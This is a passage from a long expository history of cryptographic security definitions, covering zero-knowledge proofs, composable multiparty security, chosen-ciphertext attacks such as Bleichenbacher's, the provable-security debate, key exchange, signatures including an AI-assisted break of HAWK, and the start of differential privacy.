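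Since the two graphs are isomorphic, H has the same distribution whichever one the simulator started from. However V\* chooses its question, H gives no information about the simulator's guess, so the guess is right with probability exactly one half, and the simulator needs an average of two tries per round. Many tries in a row could fail, so the definition limits only the simulator's average running time. Discarding the failed attempts doesn't distort the result, because they look the same to V\* as successful ones. The recorded conversations therefore have exactly the same distribution as real ones.

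Suppose a verifier could use a real conversation to compute something new, such as φ. The same computation would have to work equally well on a simulated conversation, since otherwise it would distinguish the two. But the verifier could have run the simulator itself, using only the two graphs and its own program. So it can't compute anything after the proof that it couldn't have computed before. Anyone can find φ in seconds when there are only four points, but the proof doesn't make it any easier.

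The simulator can produce convincing conversations without knowing φ, but a cheating prover can't, because only the simulator can rewind the verifier. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) compares rewinding to restoring a saved snapshot of a virtual machine. A prover facing a live verifier gets only one attempt at each question. A recording of the proof convinces nobody else, since the verifier could have made it without the prover.

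Lindell points out that semantic security already had this form. Suppose an adversary A guesses some fact about a message from its ciphertext. A simulator without the ciphertext can encrypt a string of zeros, give the result to A, and repeat A's answer. If A did noticeably worse on the encrypted zeros than on the real ciphertext, it could tell the two encryptions apart, and the scheme would fail the two-message test.

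Goldreich and colleagues proved that, if secure encryption exists, every statement with a short, easily checked written proof also has a zero-knowledge proof. Without such a general result, zero knowledge would have been a curiosity, limited to a few problems about graphs and squares. They needed a zero-knowledge proof for only one NP-complete problem, and they chose colouring the points of a graph with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour.

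Their protocol needs a *commitment*, the digital version of a sealed envelope. The receiver can't see what is inside, and the sender can't change it. In each round, the prover shuffles the three colours, seals the colour of each point in a separate envelope, and sends them all. The verifier picks one line and opens the envelopes at its two ends. It sees two different colours, which are random because of the shuffle. If no valid colouring exists, at least one line won't have two different colours at its ends, so in a graph with E lines the verifier has at least a 1/E chance of catching the prover in each round. After nE rounds, the prover's chance of escaping is below e⁻ⁿ. The simulator guesses which line the verifier will pick, puts two different colours at its ends, and fills the other envelopes with zeros. Most of its envelopes have the wrong contents, so the simulation works only as long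 as the verifier can't see inside the unopened ones.

### The first definition fails when used twice

In the 1985 definition of zero-knowledge, the verifier started with only the statement to be proved. Several groups independently noticed that this definition probably did not guarantee that a proof was safe to run twice. Goldreich and Krawczyk confirmed this in *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* with a protocol that is zero-knowledge when run once but leaks a secret when run again.

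Their protocol uses a set of strings, which we can call passwords. No efficient algorithm can find a password or tell a random password from a random string. The verifier sends the prover a random string. If it is a password, the prover reveals a secret that the verifier couldn't have computed. If it isn't, the prover sends back a randomly chosen password.

In a single run, the verifier has almost no chance of guessing a password, and the one the prover sends back looks like random noise, so a simulator can send random noise instead. But in a second run, the verifier can send the password it received in the first, and the prover then reveals the secret.

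The repaired definition gives the verifier an extra input, called the auxiliary input, which can be any string. The simulator receives the same string and must still succeed. If the string is a password, the verifier gets the secret but the simulator can't compute it, so the protocol correctly fails this definition.

Goldreich and Oren (1994) proved in *Definitions and Properties of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* that proofs meeting the new definition remain zero-knowledge when run one after another. Whatever the verifier retains from the first run becomes its auxiliary input in the second. A simulator for both runs can forge the first conversation and pass it as auxiliary input to the simulator for the second run. Goldwasser and colleagues adopted the same change in their 1989 version. They thought a good definition should make it possible to prove facts that intuitively must be true, and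 without the auxiliary input they could not prove that repetition was safe.

The change excluded no zero-knowledge proof then known, because all of them already met an even stricter definition, in which one simulator works for all verifiers and uses them as black boxes. The original flaw was also narrower than it looked. In *Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proofs with Efficient Provers*, Birrell and Vadhan (2009) showed that if the prover is efficient too, a proof that meets the 1985 definition still meets it after any fixed number of repetitions. The counterexample falls outside this result because its guard needs unlimited computing power.

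But even the repaired definition didn't make it safe to run two proofs at the same time. Goldreich and Krawczyk constructed two protocols based on a large collection of password sets. In the first, the prover names a set and reveals a secret if the verifier can supply a password from it. In the second, the verifier names a set and the prover supplies a password from it. Each protocol is harmless alone, but a verifier taking part in both at once can copy the set's name from the first into the second, receive a password, and use it to get the secret.

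They also showed a problem with running all the rounds of the graph isomorphism proof at once to save time. The simulator above would then have to guess 40 coin tosses together, which takes about a trillion tries. No cleverer black-box simulator can exist unless there is an efficient algorithm for graph isomorphism itself. This rules out the only known way of proving the faster version safe, though it doesn't give anyone an attack on it.

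### The trusted party

Goldwasser and colleagues wanted to use zero-knowledge proofs inside larger protocols. Suppose a protocol would be secure if, at some point, an angel told one player whether another was telling the truth. The researchers wanted to replace the angel with a zero-knowledge proof, and they believed their definition allowed this. But nobody could state the general theorem without a general definition of a secure protocol.

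In 1987, *How to Play Any Mental Game*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, gave an algorithm that takes the rules of any game with hidden information, such as poker, an auction or an election, and produces a protocol for playing it without a trusted party. The protocol leaks no partial information as long as most of the players are honest. The method starts from a protocol that is secure when players follow it but try to learn more from the messages they see. It then makes each player prove that every message they send is the one the protocol requires, given their secret cards or bids. These proofs are zero-knowledge, so they don't reveal the secrets.

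Cryptographers came to define security for protocols that compute on private inputs by imagining a trusted party. Suppose two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. In the *ideal world*, each privately tells the trusted party a number, and the trusted party announces who is richer. In the real world, they have no trusted party and exchange messages with each other instead. The real protocol is secure if, for every efficient adversary attacking it, some adversary in the ideal world, called a simulator, can achieve the same result.

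The simplest case is an adversary who follows the protocol but studies the messages afterwards. Let the players' inputs be x and y, and let f₁(x, y) and f₂(x, y) be the results they should receive. As Lindell formulates it, there must be a simulator S₁ for the first player such that no efficient test can distinguish

(S₁(x, f₁(x, y)), f₁(x, y), f₂(x, y)) from (first player's view, first player's output, second player's output).

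The simulator receives only the first player's input and result, so those must be enough to reconstruct everything that player saw. The same condition applies to the second player.

The definition must include the outputs because it would otherwise accept some insecure protocols. Suppose the task is to give Alice a random secret bit and Bob nothing, and an insecure protocol has Bob toss a coin and send her the result. His view is just a random bit, which is easy to simulate. But his bit always equals Alice's output, while a simulated bit matches it only half the time, so a test given both can distinguish the real protocol from the simulation.

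By the same comparison, Lipton's trick makes mental poker insecure. With a trusted dealer, Bob learns only his own five cards. In the protocol, he also learns whether each encrypted card is a square. A simulator given only Bob's hand could not reliably reproduce that information.

Some problems remain even in the ideal world. A millionaire can lie to the trusted party about his fortune. If two employees compute their average salary, each can work out what the other earns, however good the protocol. The definition guarantees only that the protocol is no worse than the trusted party. People still have to decide whether they should compute the result at all.

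Cryptographers sometimes also have to weaken the ideal world. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson explain in *How to Solve any Multi-Party Protocol Problem* that, without an honest majority, dishonest players can stop the protocol and prevent the others from getting their results. The ideal world must then let the adversary do this too. According to Rogaway, cryptographic definitions commonly allow whatever is unavoidable and require that nothing worse can happen.

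### Rival definitions

Researchers at first defined privacy and correctness separately, which missed some attacks. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, Bob might turn Alice's encrypted bid into an encrypted bid one dollar higher without being able to read it. An attacker can similarly flip a bit encrypted with Goldwasser and Micali's scheme. No bid has leaked and the highest bidder wins, so the auction meets both definitions. Bob couldn't do this if an auctioneer collected the bids in private.

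In 1991, Micali and Rogaway, and separately Donald Beaver, published definitions that combined the requirements. Micali and Rogaway used a strict form of simulation, in which the simulator could not rewind the adversary, and required the players' messages to fix their inputs by a certain point in the protocol. Beaver defined security by comparing protocols. One protocol is at least as resilient as another if an adversary can do no more damage to it, and a protocol is secure if it is at least as resilient as the one with the trusted party.

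Canetti (2000), in *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols*, kept the general approach of the earlier definitions but changed and simplified the details. Canetti also proved a composition theorem, which states that if a large protocol is secure when a trusted party carries out some of its steps, it stays secure when real protocols carry out those steps one at a time. The paper settled the rivalry among the earlier definitions by offering a simpler one that other people could build on. It did not prove them all equivalent, unlike the work that had merged the three definitions of encryption without dispute.

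### Security in any company

Canetti's theorem didn't cover protocols that run at the same time, as they do on the internet. *On the Composition of Secure Multi Party Protocols* explains that the known protocols for joint computation relied on a broadcast channel, which the players had to build out of ordinary connections. When a third or more of the players may be corrupt, the method of building this channel doesn't compose, so the protocols that use it don't either. One solution was to relax the definition of secure computation slightly so that the players didn't need broadcast.

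Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, took the opposite approach and strengthened the definition. Birgit Pfitzmann and Michael Waidner published a closely related framework in the same year. The main addition in Canetti's is an algorithm called the *environment*, which represents everything else that is happening on the network. It chooses the players' inputs, reads their outputs, and can exchange messages with the adversary throughout. A protocol is *universally composable* if, for every efficient adversary, there is a simulator such that every efficient environment Z satisfies

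|Pr[Z outputs 1 with the real protocol and adversary] − Pr[Z outputs 1 with the trusted party and simulator]| ≤ ε(n).

The composition theorem is that such a protocol can replace the trusted party inside any larger protocol, even when many copies run at once. The proof resembles the one for Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme, where we changed 000 into 111 one bit at a time. Suppose a large protocol calls on a trusted party 100 times, and we replace these calls one by one with the real protocol. If some environment detects the overall change with advantage δ, at least one replacement must account for at least δ/100. We can treat everything outside that call, including the other 99 calls, as a single environment that distinguishes the real protocol from the trusted party with advantage at least δ/100. If the protocol is universally composable, this advantage must be negligible, and therefore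 so must δ.

For this theorem to hold, the simulator can no longer rewind the environment and try again. As a result, Canetti and Fischlin showed in *Universally Composable Commitments*, two parties with no outside help cannot meet the definition even for a commitment scheme (the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope).

In the ideal world, Alice gives the trusted party a bit, and the trusted party tells Bob only that she has committed to one. When she opens the commitment, the trusted party tells him the bit. Suppose a two-party protocol achieved the same thing.

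A dishonest Alice may simply pass on messages from the environment, which runs Alice's honest program with a bit it chose. In the ideal world, the simulator has to give the trusted party a bit as soon as the commitment is made. If it gives the wrong bit, Bob will later receive that wrong bit and the environment will detect the difference. The simulator must therefore work out the bit from the commitment messages alone, without rewinding.

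A dishonest Bob could then run the same simulator on messages from an honest Alice, and read her bit before she opens the envelope. This would make the protocol insecure, so no such protocol exists. (Another impossibility result from 2001 concerned a simulation-based definition of program obfuscation.)

The simulator needs some power that a real cheater lacks. In ordinary zero-knowledge proofs, that power is rewinding. Canetti and Fischlin instead let both parties use a public random string that they trust somebody else to have chosen properly. In the ideal world, the simulator chooses the string and can hide a trapdoor in it, which lets it read commitments. Bob can't do this in the real world. In *New Notions of Security* (2004), Prabhakaran and Sahai avoided the trusted string by changing the definition to give the adversary and the environment some extra computing power.

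### Rogaway's doubts

In 2004, Rogaway called these frameworks probably the most important work on definitions in cryptography at the time. He thought the field was in a "crisis of complexity", with definitions and proofs so complicated that they no longer convinced him. He hoped that composition would let people build proofs from smaller parts. But the new definitions were also long and complex, and he still found them imprecise in places.

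The history of Canetti's paper supports this complaint. It first appeared in 2000 as *A unified framework for analyzing security of protocols*, and Canetti was still publishing revisions in December 2018. One answer was to make the framework smaller. In 2015, Canetti, Asaf Cohen and Yehuda Lindell published *A Simpler Variant of Universally Composable Security for Standard Multiparty Computation*, which fixes the set of players in advance and builds in the communication between them. Another answer was to hide the complexity from most users. In *A Composable Cryptographic Library with Nested Operations*, Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner offered idealised cryptographic operations that automated proof tools could work with. They also gave a real implementation and proved it secure.

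Rogaway also thought that simulators suited some goals better than others. In a zero-knowledge proof, the simulator expresses the idea that the verifier could have produced the conversation alone. For commitments and for distributing keys, he saw it as more of a technical device. The stronger definition can still be useful for commitments, as the auction shows. A commitment may hide a bid and prevent the bidder from changing it, yet still let a rival commit to a related bid. Canetti and Fischlin's definition rules this out. Rogaway's objection has more force against the impossibility result, because a commitment protocol with no suitable simulator fails the definition, but that alone doesn't give anyone a way to cheat.

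Rogaway's last doubt was whether a description of the ideal world could express everything people want from a protocol. In voting, for example, preventing bribery and coercion requires that voters be unable to prove to anyone else how they voted. A trusted party that collects the votes and announces the total gives voters no receipts, but in a real protocol a voter could keep the coin tosses used to encrypt the vote and show them to a briber. Rogaway saw no reason to assume that choosing an ideal voting protocol would settle whether a real one could allow this.

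## 1990–2026: How practitioners came to accept the definitions, and who objected

While theorists were refining these definitions, Rogaway recalls, they and the engineers who built encryption products went to separate conferences, and neither group thought the other had much to say. The engineers mostly ignored the definitions because provably secure schemes were slow, the theorems described what happens as keys grow without limit, and the attacks that theorists worried about seemed far-fetched. Many engineers changed their minds after one of those attacks worked against web servers, and after some theorists rewrote their definitions with products in mind.

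### Attackers who can get messages decrypted

Goldwasser and Micali's adversary can encrypt anything with the public key, but nobody decrypts anything for it. Moni Naor and Moti Yung gave it more power in 1990, and Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon gave it more still in 1991. Both pairs kept the two-message game and changed only what the adversary can have decrypted before it says which message the "challenge" ciphertext contains:

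| Attack model | What the adversary can have decrypted |
|---|---|
| Chosen-plaintext | Nothing |
| Non-adaptive chosen-ciphertext | Anything, until it receives the challenge |
| Adaptive chosen-ciphertext | Anything before or after the challenge, except the challenge itself |

Cryptographers nicknamed the non-adaptive version the lunchtime attack because it resembles using a colleague's computer only while the colleague is out. In all three games, the adversary's advantage is 2·Pr[correct guess] − 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an adversary who is always right.

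Goldwasser and Micali's scheme fails the adaptive game. Anyone can flip an encrypted bit without reading it, so the adversary flips the bit in the challenge ciphertext, has the result decrypted, and reverses the answer to recover the original bit. The rules allow this because they only forbid decrypting the challenge itself.

The same trick can do damage even when nobody decrypts anything for the attacker, as when a bidder turns a rival's encrypted bid into one a dollar higher. In 1991 Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Naor called encryption that prevents this *non-malleable*. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) gave a simpler definition. The adversary sees an encryption of a random message x, then outputs a different ciphertext, which encrypts some message x′, along with a relation R, such as "x′ is x plus one". The scheme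 is non-malleable if R holds between x and x′ hardly more often than between an independently chosen random message and x′.

There were now six definitions, one for each combination of a goal (indistinguishability or non-malleability) and one of three attack models. For each pair of definitions, Bellare and colleagues either proved that any scheme meeting one also meets the other, or built a scheme that meets one but not the other.

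One of their counterexamples modifies a scheme that resists lunchtime attacks so that it encrypts each message twice, once as it is and once with every bit flipped. The receiver decrypts the first half and ignores the second. The new scheme still hides the message from a lunchtime attacker, but anyone can swap the two halves to produce a valid encryption of the flipped message. Resisting lunchtime attacks therefore doesn't make a scheme non-malleable.

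A scheme that resists adaptive attacks also prevents adversaries from turning ciphertexts into related ones. Suppose some adversary B could do this. We could then use B to win the adaptive game. We draw two messages x₀ and x₁ at random, submit them, and give the challenge ciphertext to B, which returns a new ciphertext and a relation R. We have the new ciphertext decrypted, which the rules allow, and check whether R holds between x₀ and the result. If it does, we answer 0, and otherwise we toss a coin. Our advantage is exactly half of B's.

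A scheme that is indistinguishable under adaptive attack therefore meets the other five definitions too, and Bellare and colleagues proposed that "chosen-ciphertext attack" should from then on mean the adaptive kind. Sloan's three definitions of secrecy had turned out to be equivalent. These six did not, and cryptographers settled on one of them because it implied the rest and was the most useful for building larger protocols. (Even its wording needed more work. In 2009 Bellare, Dennis Hofheinz and Eike Kiltz found that researchers were forbidding the decryption of the challenge in several different ways, and that the resulting definitions were not all equivalent.)

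An engineer could still object that the game was absurd, because an adversary who can get messages decrypted would start with the one it cares about. Bellare and colleagues granted that the rules look artificial if taken too literally, but replied that key-exchange protocols create much the same situation.

### A million messages to a web server

In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how an attacker could use a server's error messages to decrypt RSA ciphertexts. RSA encrypts a message m by raising it to a public power e and taking the remainder after dividing by a public number n. Multiplying the encryption of m by the encryption of s therefore gives an encryption of m × s. Under PKCS #1, the standard then in use, the sender formatted the message before encrypting it as the bytes 00 and 02, at least eight random non-zero bytes, a zero byte and the data. A server that decrypted something without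 this format sent back an error message.

Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* describes an attack that needs only the server's error message. As a simplified example, suppose that the RSA modulus n is 1,000 and that the server accepts only numbers from 200 to 299. An attacker has intercepted an encryption of 243 but knows only that the number is in that range. Multiplying it by 2, 3 and 4 gives 486, 729 and 972, which the server rejects. Multiplying by 5 gives 1,215, which leaves a remainder of 215 when divided by n, and the server accepts it. Five times the secret number must therefore be between 1,200 and 1,299, so the number itself is between 240 and 259. Later the attacker multiplies by 30, which gives 7,290 and leaves 290. The server accepts this too, which narrows the range to between 240 and 243.

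Bleichenbacher expected the attack to take about a million (2²⁰) messages with a 1,024-bit key, and in his tests it took between 300,000 and 2 million. It worked against SSL, the protocol that protected web connections, where the encrypted number was the secret that browser and server used to make their keys. He ran the tests on a simulated server, and Hal Finney checked three real ones for him. Two were vulnerable. One checked only the format, and another made more checks but sent a different alert for each kind of failure. The third revealed nothing the attack could use.

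Bleichenbacher noted that people often dismissed weakness to chosen ciphertexts as theoretical, because they imagined an attacker who could get any ciphertext decrypted in full. His attacker got only one bit of information per message, from a server working as designed.

SET, a protocol for card payments, served as a rough control group, because its designers had deliberately chosen encryption that did more than resist eavesdroppers. *RSA Material on PKCS#1 Crack* (1998), a mailing-list repost of RSA's own notice about the attack, listed SSL servers as potentially vulnerable and SET as safe. RSA had customers to reassure, so the notice isn't neutral evidence, but it is consistent with the theory.

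Bleichenbacher recommended fixing the problem with *plaintext-aware* encryption, in which nobody can make a valid ciphertext without already knowing the message inside. The new version of the PKCS #1 standard used OAEP, a scheme of this type that the theorists Bellare and Rogaway had published in 1994.

### Numbers in place of limits

OAEP was usable partly because Bellare and Rogaway had set out to write theory that engineers could use. They began by dropping asymptotic guarantees, which describe what happens as the key length grows. An engineer can't use such a guarantee to work out how secure a 128-bit key is, and it doesn't apply to most block ciphers, which come in only one or a few fixed sizes.

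In *concrete security*, a scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no adversary that runs for t steps has an advantage of ε or more. Albrecht's lecture slides, *Definitions!*, give the example of t = 2⁶⁴ and ε = 2⁻⁶⁴. An adversary could repeat such an attack 2⁶⁴ times to be fairly sure of success, which would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. For comparison, 190 billion ARM chips running at two billion steps a second for a century would complete about 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

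Concrete security also shows how much protection a reduction gives. Suppose a proof turns any attack on a scheme into a method for solving a hard problem, but the method's chance of success is the attack's chance divided by the number of messages sent. If nobody can solve the problem with probability above 2⁻⁸⁰, and users send 2⁴⁰ messages, the theorem guarantees only that attacks succeed with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰. An asymptotic theorem does not show this loss, because a negligible quantity multiplied by a polynomial is still negligible. Researchers began competing to reduce the loss once they had to state it.

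Block ciphers got a usable definition in the same style. The adversary sends blocks of its choice to a box and gets blocks back. In one game, the box encrypts them with a random key. In the other, it applies a random permutation of all possible blocks. The cipher is good to the extent that no reasonable adversary can tell which game it is in. Rogaway admits that few real attackers can have arbitrary blocks encrypted. He defends the definition because ciphers such as AES seem to meet it, it makes proofs about larger schemes simple, and weaker, more realistic definitions had not helped anyone design anything.

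### Random oracles

Bellare and Rogaway's other concession to practice was more controversial. Many efficient schemes use a hash function, a public algorithm that scrambles an input of any length into a short output. Designers wanted to treat the output as random, but a fixed public algorithm isn't random, and schemes whose proofs relied only on its known properties were slow.

In the *random-oracle model*, everyone, including the adversary, can instead consult an imaginary public box. The box gives a random answer to each new input and repeats that answer whenever the input is submitted again. Cryptographers prove their scheme secure in this setting. Engineers then replace the box with a real hash function and hope the scheme remains secure. OAEP's proof used this model.

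Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed in 1998 that a signature scheme can be designed to be insecure with every possible hash function. Their counterexample adds a trap to a secure signature scheme. Before signing a message, the signer treats it as a program, runs the program on its own text, and compares the output with the hash of that text. If they match, the signer reveals the secret key.

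The scheme is provably secure in the random oracle model despite the trap, because no program can predict, except by luck, a random answer that depends on the program's own text. But it is insecure with any real hash function, because an attacker can submit that function's code as the message. The outputs then match, and the signer reveals the key. The full construction needs extra machinery to keep the signer's running time within bounds.

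The result proves that no general theorem can carry security over from the random-oracle model to real systems. It doesn't give an attack on OAEP or any other scheme in use, and nobody would build such a signer. Rogaway replies that the standard model is unrealistic too, since real computers take time, use power and leak radiation. That is fair, but it is a reason to distrust both models rather than to trust the random-oracle model. Engineers mostly chose the faster schemes. In 1998 Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup published a fairly efficient scheme that resisted adaptive attacks without random oracles, but OAEP went into the RSA standard.

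### The goal nobody had defined

Practitioners had pursued authenticated encryption, which protects messages against both reading and forgery, for decades before it was defined in 2000. Rogaway thinks the main reason for the delay is that nobody noticed there was anything to define. Cryptographers already had definitions of privacy for encryption and of unforgeability for authentication tags, the short codes that reveal tampering, and people who wanted both properties encrypted the message and added a tag.

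But practitioners could combine encryption and authentication in several ways, some of them insecure. Suppose a sender encrypts a message and attaches an authentication tag computed from the original text. Even if the encryption and the tag each meet their own security definition, the tag can be the same every time the text is the same, which lets an eavesdropper tell when the sender repeats a message.

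In the version that Rogaway describes, the sender encrypts each message with a key and a *nonce*, a number that must never repeat. The adversary can enter either of two contests:

- **Privacy:** it chooses messages and nonces, receives either real ciphertexts or random strings of the same length, and tries to tell which.
- **Authenticity:** it collects real ciphertexts for messages of its choice, then tries to produce a new one that the receiver will accept.

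Albrecht sketches why a scheme that does well on both privacy and integrity also resists chosen-ciphertext attacks. If the adversary asks the receiver to decrypt a ciphertext it made up, the receiver will almost certainly refuse. We can therefore replace the receiver with a program that rejects every new ciphertext, and the adversary won't notice the difference. The only useful thing left for the adversary to do is have messages encrypted, which the privacy contest already covers.

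Soon after the definition appeared, Charanjit Jutla designed a scheme that provided both properties with little more computation than encryption alone. Rogaway points out that it would have been hard to tell whether such an intricate design worked without knowing exactly what it was meant to achieve. The National Security Agency proposed a rival scheme, Dual Counter Mode, which Rogaway broke in less than a day. In his experience, the first person to define a complicated goal can usually break all the existing protocols for it with little effort.

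### What went into the standards

Web encryption took much longer to catch up. SSL's successor, TLS, computed a tag on each message, padded the message to a whole number of blocks, and then encrypted everything. The receiver had to decrypt the message and process the padding before it could check the tag. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) recounts what followed. Neal Koblitz is one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and he and Alfred Menezes have spent years criticising security proofs.

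In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that the way TLS combined authentication tags with encryption was secure and said current implementations were safe, but his model left out the padding. Two years later Brice Canvel and three colleagues sent altered ciphertexts to a server and used its response time to learn whether the padding or the tag had failed, which revealed parts of the message. TLS 1.1 included a change meant to make the two failures look alike. In 2011 Kenneth Paterson, Thomas Ristenpart and Thomas Shrimpton proved the new version secure, provided that an attacker could not tell the two failures apart. In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Paterson measured the small timing difference that remained and used it to attack the protocol.

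TLS 1.3, published in 2018, ended the cycle by allowing only authenticated encryption. It also stopped using RSA encryption to send keys, a feature that Bleichenbacher had attacked twenty years earlier. AQtive Guard's *Chosen ciphertext attacks* notes that every version up to 1.2 had supported it.

By 2016 the definitions had become entry requirements. That year the US standards institute NIST invited proposals for *post-quantum* schemes, which are meant to resist attackers with quantum computers. For general-purpose encryption, it asked for indistinguishability under adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, against an adversary who can obtain up to 2⁶⁴ decryptions. For signatures, it asked that nobody be able to forge one on a new message, even after seeing signatures on up to 2⁶⁴ messages of their choice. Theorists developed these goals in the 1980s and 1990s, and the 2⁶⁴ limit is an example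 of concrete security, which puts numbers on an attacker's resources.

### The case against "provable security"

Koblitz and Menezes began their criticism with *Another Look at “Provable Security”* (2004), in which they argued that common sense sometimes gave convincing reasons to reject what the formal proofs seemed to show. They later wrote that the word "proof" suggests certainty and discourages outsiders from asking questions. They would have preferred "argument".

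Goldreich replied with a combative essay, *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006). He acknowledged that he had written dozens of papers and a two-volume book in the style under attack. He argued that designers can use intuition when they know roughly what conditions a system will meet, but that a cryptographic system has to work in conditions an enemy chooses after the design is finished, and chooses because the designer didn't foresee them. The only assumptions he would allow about the enemy were about its computing power.

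He also thought his opponents blamed proofs for the failures of definitions. People had proved that certain schemes hid the key, and attackers then read the messages. The proofs were correct, but they established the wrong property. Practical people call some worries contrived, and he pointed out that they had once said the same of chosen-ciphertext attacks.

Bleichenbacher's attack makes that last point hard to dismiss. But Koblitz and Menezes have since collected many failures, and Goldreich's answer covers some of them better than others.

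Some of the proofs were wrong. The best-known case is OAEP, which went into the RSA standard before Shoup found a gap in its proof, seven years after the proof was published. He showed that no standard argument could fill the gap for OAEP in general. Other researchers then proved that OAEP is secure when combined with RSA, so users had been safe, but largely by luck. Rogaway's authenticated encryption scheme OCB2 had a more serious flaw. He published it with a proof in 2004, the international standards body ISO adopted it in 2009, and researchers found practical attacks in 2018. Koblitz and Menezes list ten important proofs with errors, seven of them from the field's two most prestigious conferences. They blame deadlines, pressure to publish, and the habit of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers aren't expected to read.

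Goldreich would say that mistakes call for more rigour, and that schemes based on intuition fail far more often than proven ones. He is probably right about the failure rates, but he gives no figures. Koblitz and Menezes don't say how many proofs have held up either, so neither side can tell an engineer how much a proof lowers the odds of a break.

Other proofs were correct but guaranteed very little. Cryptographers first defined the security of encryption and signatures for a single user. An attacker with a one-in-a-billion chance against any one person may be able to attack a billion people with about the same effort, and can then expect to succeed against one. A standard argument extends most proofs to many users, but it weakens the guarantee in proportion to the number of users, sometimes until it is useless. Goldreich agreed that such losses matter, and called it a mistake to think the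 theory is only about polynomial time.

Other proofs apply to something slightly different from the real system. In 2009 Lindell proved the security of a version of the method that Bluetooth devices use to agree on a key. The devices exchange points on a curve, and their owner compares two six-digit numbers to check that nobody has interfered. Lindell's version computed those numbers from both coordinates of each point, but real devices used only one. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann changed the other coordinate to zero. The comparison didn't detect the change, and in a quarter of attempts both devices ended up with a key that the attacker knew.

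The two sides reversed their usual roles over random oracles. Goldreich, who had helped find the counterexample, wanted to abolish the model because people mistook a useful check for a guarantee. Koblitz and Menezes defended it. They wrote that in more than two decades nobody had found a failure that wasn't contrived, and that some schemes designed to avoid random oracles were easier to attack in practice. The record of real attacks they cite supports the model, though Goldreich's warning about what looks contrived applies here too.

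Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs rule out whole classes of attack, and that difficulty finding a proof can point to a weakness in the design. They object mostly to how much people conclude from proofs, and these criticisms are not an argument for returning to the methods of the 1970s.

### Key exchange, where the definitions still compete

Two computers that want to communicate securely usually begin by agreeing on a temporary key. Bellare and Rogaway published a definition of security for this step in 1993. Their adversary controls the network. It can read, alter, delay or invent messages, start any number of sessions, steal the keys of some sessions and take over some participants. It then picks a session, receives either the real key or a random one, and must tell which one it received.

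The adversary could win trivially by stealing the chosen key from the computer at the other end. The definition has to forbid this, so it must state exactly which two sessions belong together. Bellare and Rogaway first matched sessions whose records of the conversation agreed. In 1995 they tried an abstract matching function, which Rogaway regretted almost immediately. In 2000, with David Pointcheval, they switched to explicit session labels. Meanwhile, Rackoff had found a protocol that met the definition but was unsafe in use, because Bellare and Rogaway had required the adversary to stop once it received the test key.

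Canetti and Krawczyk's 2001 definition became widely accepted, but it too has a gap. A thief who steals Alice's long-term key can always impersonate Alice, but under some protocols that meet the definition, the thief can also impersonate Bob to Alice. A 2007 definition by Brian LaMacchia, Kristin Lauter and Anton Mityagin rules this out, yet neither definition implies the other, because they let the adversary steal different secrets. Universal composability offers another way to define the same goal. The argument over encryption ended because one definition implied its rivals, but no definition of key exchange implies all the others, since there are many reasonable views about which thefts a protocol should survive.

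### A broken definition and a broken scheme

In *Another look at security definitions* (2013), Koblitz and Menezes turned from criticizing proofs to criticizing definitions. One of their best examples concerns digital signatures. The standard definition, which Goldwasser, Micali and Ronald Rivest proposed in 1984 and NIST still uses, requires that nobody can forge a signature on a new message. Suppose an online lottery asks players to sign their chosen numbers, and Alice wins. Before she can collect, Bob constructs a new key pair under which Alice's signature on the winning number is also valid, and claims the prize. The scheme still meets the definition, because Bob hasn't forged a signature on a new message.

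In 1984 people thought of digital signatures as better versions of ink ones, and nobody had a motive to claim someone else's. By 2015 attackers had a motive, because researchers found that the same trick worked against a draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. An attacker could have used it to obtain a certificate for any website. The designers fixed the protocol before launch.

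HAWK failed in the opposite way. It was a candidate in NIST's search for additional post-quantum signature schemes and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from a non-specialist researcher, had found a much faster way to recover HAWK's secret keys. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

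HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of working out how two lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) match up. Earlier researchers had shown that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid, but nobody knew whether HAWK's grid had one that could feasibly be found until the model found one. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million.

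Anyone who has the secret key can sign anything, so this is a break under the 1984 definition and every other serious proposal. Cryptographers had overestimated how hard a particular mathematical problem is, but they didn't need to change their definition of a secure signature. Anthropic reported no effect on the other candidates. HAWK's designers helped to verify the attack (The Hacker News, 2026) and then withdrew the scheme. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, took the withdrawal as a sign that NIST's evaluation process was working. Wetmore writes for Entrust, a security company, but the conclusion seems right, since nobody had yet deployed HAWK.

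The new attack still takes exponential time, so it doesn't make HAWK asymptotically insecure, and the larger versions remain impractical to attack. But users would need keys twice as long to get the security originally promised, and small keys were much of HAWK's appeal.

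## 1977–2006: From anonymised records to differential privacy

Publishing statistics from a census or a hospital poses a problem that encrypting messages doesn't, because the publisher wants strangers to learn something from the data. In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. As Dwork pointed out in *Differential Privacy* (2006), his standard is very close to semantic security, which Goldwasser and Micali defined five years later.

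Stephen Fienberg and Julie McIntyre write in *Data Swapping* that most methods of the time for protecting published data had essentially no formal statistical content. A few computer scientists, including Richard Lipton, who also broke mental poker, did define exactly what counted as a successful attack. Dwork thinks those definitions would now look too narrow, because cryptographers have since learned how dangerous partial information can be.

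### Hiding each person in a group

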